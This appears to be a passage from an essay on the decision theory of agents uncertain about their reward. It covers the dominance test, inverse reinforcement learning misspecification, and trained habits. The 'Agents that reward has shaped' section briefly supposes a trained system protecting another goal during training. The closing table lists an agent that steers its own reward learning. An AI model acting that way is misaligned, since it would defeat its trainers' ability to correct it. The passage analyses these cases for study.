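Adding a dish that nobody should choose makes the voting cook switch from soup to fish. An agent that maximised expected reward could have made either choice, given suitable beliefs about its reward. But no belief would lead such an agent to make certain other choices, and an exact test can identify them.

### The dominance test

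With finitely many actions and candidate rewards, an action is optimal under some belief if and only if it is not strictly dominated, meaning no alternative, including random mixtures of actions, is better under every candidate reward. David Pearce proved this in 1984 for games, where the opponent's move corresponds to the true reward. Abraham Wald had earlier proved a more general result, and de Oliveira and Lamba credit both in *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025).

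In the three-action example, soup scores 6 under both rewards. If it scored only 4, a coin toss between steak and fish would strictly dominate it, averaging 5 under either reward. No belief about the rewards could then justify making soup, because at least one of steak and fish would have an expected score of 5 or more. Comparing soup with one dish at a time would miss this, since soup would still beat steak under R2 and fish under R1.

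One half of the theorem is easy. If an alternative is better under every candidate, its average is higher whatever the probabilities. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) proves the other half by separating two convex sets, which are sets that contain the whole straight line between any two of their points:

1. Plot each available mixture as a point whose coordinates are its advantages over the action in question, one for each candidate reward. The action itself is at the origin. These points form a convex set, because mixing two policies averages their advantages.
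2. Mark the region where every coordinate is positive. It is also convex, and if nothing strictly dominates the action, the two sets do not overlap.
3. A straight line (or a plane, with more candidates) then separates them. In other words, there are weights for which the weighted sum of advantages is never above zero for an available mixture and never below zero in the positive region.
4. None of the weights can be negative, because the sum would then fall below zero far enough out in the positive region. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities, and under this belief no alternative has a higher mean than the action.

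When soup pays 6, steak is at (4, −6) and fish is at (−6, 4). At even odds, both average −1, so those odds justify choosing soup. When soup pays 4, steak is at (6, −4) and fish is at (−4, 6), and their midpoint, (1, 1), is in the positive region.

The test does not require probabilities or a common scale for R1 and R2. Doubling every reward under R2 moves the range of probabilities for R1 that justify soup from 0.4–0.6 to 0.57–0.75, but it cannot make that range empty.

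The test also passes actions that are optimal only under beliefs that rule out a candidate completely. A burnt steak with reward 10 under R1 and −1 under R2 is never better than a good steak, but a cook who is certain of R1 may serve either. The second part of Pearce's theorem covers beliefs that give every candidate some probability. An action is optimal under at least one such belief if and only if no alternative is at least as good under every candidate and better under at least one.

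### From actions to policies

The same proof works for policies. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) list each policy's return under each reward and prove that these lists form a convex shape with flat sides, whose corners belong to policies that never randomise. A policy that no other policy strictly dominates is therefore optimal under some belief.

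Designers who do not yet know the agent's belief can use a collection of policies that includes a best one for every choice of weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes such collections. Li and colleagues find the corners on the undominated part of the shape by solving one ordinary decision problem and then moving from corner to corner. They can do this because neighbouring policies nearly always differ in only one state.

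Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that memoryless policies can achieve every list of returns that policies with memory can, if the candidate worlds differ only in their rewards. If the worlds also differ in their transitions, memory can help. In a version of one of his examples, an agent chooses between a left and a right button, with a discount factor of 1/2. In world 1, the left button gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and the right button does nothing. In world 2, the right button gives a reward of 4 and ends the game, and the left button does nothing. A memoryless agent that tosses a coin before every press has an expected return of 0.67 in world 1 and 2.67 in world 2. An agent that tosses a coin only to choose its first button, then tries the other, has expected returns of 0.75 and 3.

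Several agents from earlier sections fail the dominance test, including the child who asks the mother and the cook with an entropy bonus, whose expected reward at temperature 1 is lower than soup's under both R1 and R2. The agent that draws one candidate at random and acts on it also fails. When R1 has probability 0.9, this agent's policy is worth 9 under R1 and 1 under R2, while making steak 76 per cent of the time and soup otherwise would be worth 9.04 and 1.44.

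Grand-Clément proves that no policy strictly dominates one selected by the worst-case rule, because a policy that was better under every candidate reward would also have a higher minimum. Each policy the rule selects is therefore optimal under some belief about the reward. The same is true of minimax regret, because a policy that was better under every candidate would lower every regret. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a related result for any rule that counts an improvement under one objective as an improvement overall when the others stay the same. With K objectives, such a rule selects an undominated policy that is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies.

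But explaining a worst-case agent's choices as maximising expected reward may require a different belief for each one. Choosing soup over steak and fish maximises expected reward only if R1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the same cook must choose between steak and a slice of bread that scores 1 under both rewards, the worst-case rule selects the bread. That choice maximises expected reward only if R1 has a probability of at most 0.1, so no single belief explains both choices.

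### When evidence arrives between choices

An agent that receives evidence over time can look irrational when it isn't. In an example from de Oliveira and Lamba, a chief executive can invest 1 in a project and then either invest another 1 or pull back. The completed project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones.

| | Never invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
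| Good conditions | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad conditions | 0 | −1 | −2 |

An executive who invests and then pulls back does worse than one who never invests, whatever the conditions. Both decisions still make sense if the executive heard good news before investing and bad news before pulling back. Likewise, an assistant that starts a task and abandons it after a user's reply may be acting sensibly.

De Oliveira and Lamba test such sequences using rules that change the agent's actions without relying on information the agent did not yet have. For example, a rule that replaces the first investment with "never invest" must also do so when the executive would have invested twice, which loses 2 in good conditions. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that no belief and no stream of evidence can justify a sequence if and only if some such rule improves it in every state of the world without making any other sequence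 worse in any state.

More data makes the test stricter. If a fraction f of many identical firms pull back, the average result of investing is at most 2(1 − f) − f. This is negative when f is above two-thirds, so the firms would have done better never to invest. De Oliveira and Lamba's theorem assumes that the evidence does not depend on what the agent does, so it doesn't cover an agent that can influence what it learns.

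### When any reward is allowed

The dominance test depends on the list of candidates. Adding a third candidate that gives soup a reward of 10 and the other dishes 0 would justify choosing even the soup that scored 4 before. If the list can include any reward, every policy passes, because every policy maximises a constant reward, so saying that an agent "maximises some reward" rules out no behaviour.

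This creates a problem for agents that learn rewards by watching people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the policy, and any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces that policy, such as one that produces it whatever the reward.

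Suppose a customer always orders soup. Three of the possible explanations are:

- The customer gets a reward of 1 for each thing they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The customer has no preferences and acts purely from habit.
- The customer gets a reward of −1 for each thing they actually do, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

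All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't distinguish them. Looking for the simplest doesn't help much either, because in any reasonable programming language all three are almost as simple as the simplest possible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation contains enough information to compute the policy, and a short program can turn the policy into any of the three.

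Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that a realistic account of a person is much more complex, because it must include the exact size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so the account would need information beyond the behaviour itself.

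Another of their results, which does not need the conjecture, is that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. If an agent gives a reward function and its reverse equal probability, the mean reward is zero everywhere, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. A robot in the off-switch game faces the same difficulty. Alice's refusal is evidence against a booking only if Rob already assumes that she tends to refuse things she doesn't want.

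Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients normative assumptions. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants. A weak assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, rules out the reversed reward but not the first explanation in the list, on which the customer never makes a mistake. An assistant that accepted that explanation would reproduce every error the customer made. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning from people, but the agent's designers have to supply a model of how people fail.

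### Errors in the model of behaviour

Designers usually choose one of three models of how people act. The *optimal* model assumes that people always take a best action. The *noisily rational* model, which Ramachandran and Amir use, assumes that people choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where β is their α. The *entropy-maximising* model assumes that people maximise reward plus an entropy bonus.

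None of the three is accurate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which errors each can tolerate under two standards: the learned reward must either have the same best policies as the true one or rank all policies in the same order.

| Model | Errors tolerated if the best policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
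| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong value of β only |
| Entropy-maximising | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, without any error, the noisily rational and entropy-maximising models reveal the whole ranking of policies. The optimal model reveals at most which policies are best, except in very small or unusual problems.

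Another customer shows why the second standard is so strict. Soup is worth 6 to this customer, steak 3 and fish 1, and the customer orders each dish in proportion to its value, so 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 infers values of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the logarithms of the true ones. It correctly concludes that soup is best. But it values a coin toss between soup and fish at 0.90, less than steak at 1.10, so it prefers steak. The customer would get 3.5 on average from the toss and only 3 from steak. An agent that is uncertain about its reward chooses between gambles all the time, so it can choose wrongly even when it knows which dish is best.

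A small error in the assumed discount factor can do more damage. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward preserves its ranking of policies only if γ is the agent's own discount factor. Suppose a learner assumes a factor of 0.99 and the correct one is 0.98. The learner cannot distinguish a reward R from R + 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Under the correct factor, the second reward ranks policies the same way as R + 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in one state and zero elsewhere, the extra term is a bonus of 10 for every arrival in that state. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the bonus can outweigh everything in R.

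Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure errors in the inferred reward on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank policies identically and 1 is the largest possible difference. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, no error bound below 0.5 can hold for every reward. This is because two rewards almost 1 apart can lead the learner to infer the same reward, which must then be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

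They also prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can guarantee a good result if the observed behaviour is slightly off. For example, a person with β = 1 who chooses between two actions whose rewards differ by 0.01 will take the better one 50.25 per cent of the time. An observer who misjudges that rate by half a percentage point may conclude that the other action is better.

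These are worst-case results. In the last example, mistaking the better action loses only 0.01, but this counts as a maximal error on Skalse and Abate's scale, which ignores the size of a reward. An agent with a prior over rewards on a common scale would treat the loss as tiny, and a prior that made huge values of Φ improbable would reduce the effect of a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might help, if the true one is still among them. An empirical study they cite, by Chan and others, found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that an approximately correct model of people yields an approximately correct reward.

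### What a reward on states cannot express

Even perfect inference cannot help if no reward function on the original states describes what someone wants. Any reward function on those states gives two policies the same value if each is expected to take every action in every state as often as the other.

Suppose a taxi driver works two nights and can earn 200 a night at the airport or 100 at the station. One plan is to toss a coin and spend both nights at the same place, which brings in 400 or 200. The other is to toss a coin for the first night and switch places on the second, which always brings in 300. Both plans give each place a probability of one half on each night, so any reward that depends only on the night and the place gives them the same expected total. But a driver who owes 300 strongly prefers the second plan. This is a simple case of risk sensitivity, which is common in people,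 although most methods for learning rewards from behaviour assume that people don't have it.

Adding the driver's earnings so far to the state solves this problem. A reward of 1 for ending the second night with at least 300 then favours the second plan, and the driver is an ordinary maximiser again. Forethought's risk-averse AI needs the same kind of addition.

This remedy fails for some goals with several objectives. Suppose a cook without soup on the menu wants to do as well as possible under whichever of R1 and R2 turns out worse. Like the cook who faces an adversary, this one strictly prefers a coin toss between steak and fish to either dish alone. No reward function can reproduce this preference, even if the state includes the complete history. Under any reward function, the value of a coin toss is the average of its two outcomes' values, so it can't be higher than both.

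These models only partly leave out agents with strict priorities. If an agent puts obedience first, no finite weight on obedience reproduces its full ranking, but in one fixed, finite problem a large enough weight selects the same best policy. Such a problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in obedience between them, and a large enough weight makes that difference outweigh any gain on the agent's other goals. The same weight may be too small in another problem.

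Goals about what an agent *could* do similarly depend on its environment. Turner and colleagues' reward for keeping options open is an ordinary reward on states, but its values come from the returns the agent can obtain in a particular environment. If that environment changes, for example because a door jams, someone has to recalculate the reward.

### Agents that reward has shaped

All these models describe agents that choose actions using a reward function or a belief about one. Alex Turner objects that training with rewards need not produce such an agent, a point he sums up as "reward is not the optimization target".

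A standard training method shows how the two can come apart. A cook keeps a number for each dish, and a higher number makes the dish more likely. After making dish a and getting reward r, the cook changes the numbers as follows:

- the number for a rises by η × r × (1 − π(a))
- the number for every other dish b falls by η × r × π(b)

Here π is the current probability of each dish and η sets the speed of learning. The reward determines how far the numbers move, but the cook never stores or predicts it. If someone reversed the payments for every dish after training ended, the cook would carry on as before.

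Training can also miss the best action entirely. Suppose R1 is right, so steak earns a reward of 10 and soup 6, but the cook starts with only a 1 in 2,000 chance of making steak on each order. Each bowl of soup makes soup more likely and steak less likely. Over 1,000 orders, there is at least a 61 per cent chance that the cook never makes steak. In that case, the reward gives the cook a strong habit of making soup, even though making steak would maximise reward.

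In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a habit is a planner that ignores the reward function. The theorems about asking and deferring do not apply to an agent that acts from habit, because it has no beliefs for an answer to change. Such an agent may still ask questions. Berant and colleagues' assistant acquired the habit of asking through training. That habit might or might not carry over to an unfamiliar kind of conversation, and the assistant would have no calculation of the value of information to correct it.

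One good reply is that some systems do contain what the models describe. In the AssistanceZero and REVOIR programs, a belief about the goal affects the choice. Another good reply is that training on many varied tasks should favour systems that work out what earns reward, because fixed habits earn less whenever the tasks change. Cohen makes this kind of argument about flexible agents.

The second reply is plausible for very capable systems but does not settle what they will aim at. A system that has worked out what earns reward may use that knowledge to pursue reward, to do what it thinks its trainers intended, or to protect some other goal during training. These aims can all produce the same behaviour throughout training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere, so tests in which the reward conflicts with the trainers' evident intention are more informative than further success on familiar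 tasks. The theorems describe how a trained language model would act if it had a certain kind of goal and belief, but whether it has them is a separate empirical question.

### The types of agent compared

The last column of the table concerns the enlarged problem, in which the agent's evidence about its reward is part of the state.

| Type of agent | Model that yields it | Assumption needed | Does it maximise expected reward in the enlarged problem? |
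|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps options open | Delayed learning of the reward | The true reward arrives later, at a time the agent cannot affect | Yes |
| Asks first | Value of information | The answer may change the choice and is worth more than asking loses | Yes |
| Defers to a human | Off-switch game | The human's decision is informative and reliable enough | Yes |
| Steers its own learning | Riggable learning process | Its actions affect which reward it learns | Only by its own count, which may fit no belief about a fixed reward |
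| Randomises over hidden targets | Repeated attempts without memory | It cannot remember what has failed | Only among policies without memory |
| Randomises for its own sake | Entropy bonus | Unpredictability earns a bonus | No |
| Randomises against an opponent | Adversary who sets the reward | The adversary knows the policy but not the outcome of the coin toss | No, it maximises the worst case |
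| Guards against the worst candidate | Worst-case rule or minimax regret | It has a list of candidates and ignores their probabilities | No, though some belief justifies each single choice |
| Avoids the unfamiliar | Golden Handcuffs prior | It thinks that very low rewards are possible | Yes, except when a mentor takes over |
| Avoids risk | Utility with diminishing returns | Each further unit is worth less to it | Yes, if the state includes its wealth and the reward is the gain in utility |
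| Optimises less hard | Quantilizer | It has a trusted distribution of actions | No |
| Leaves options unranked | Unanimity over a set of rewards | The rewards have no agreed weights | Not necessarily, because the rule leaves the final choice open |
| Puts one goal first | Lexicographic utility | No gain in a lower goal can outweigh a higher one | No, though a large finite weight can match its best policy in a fixed, finite problem |
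| Acts from trained habit | Reinforcement without a stored reward | Training shaped the policy directly | Not necessarily, because it need not have any belief about reward |
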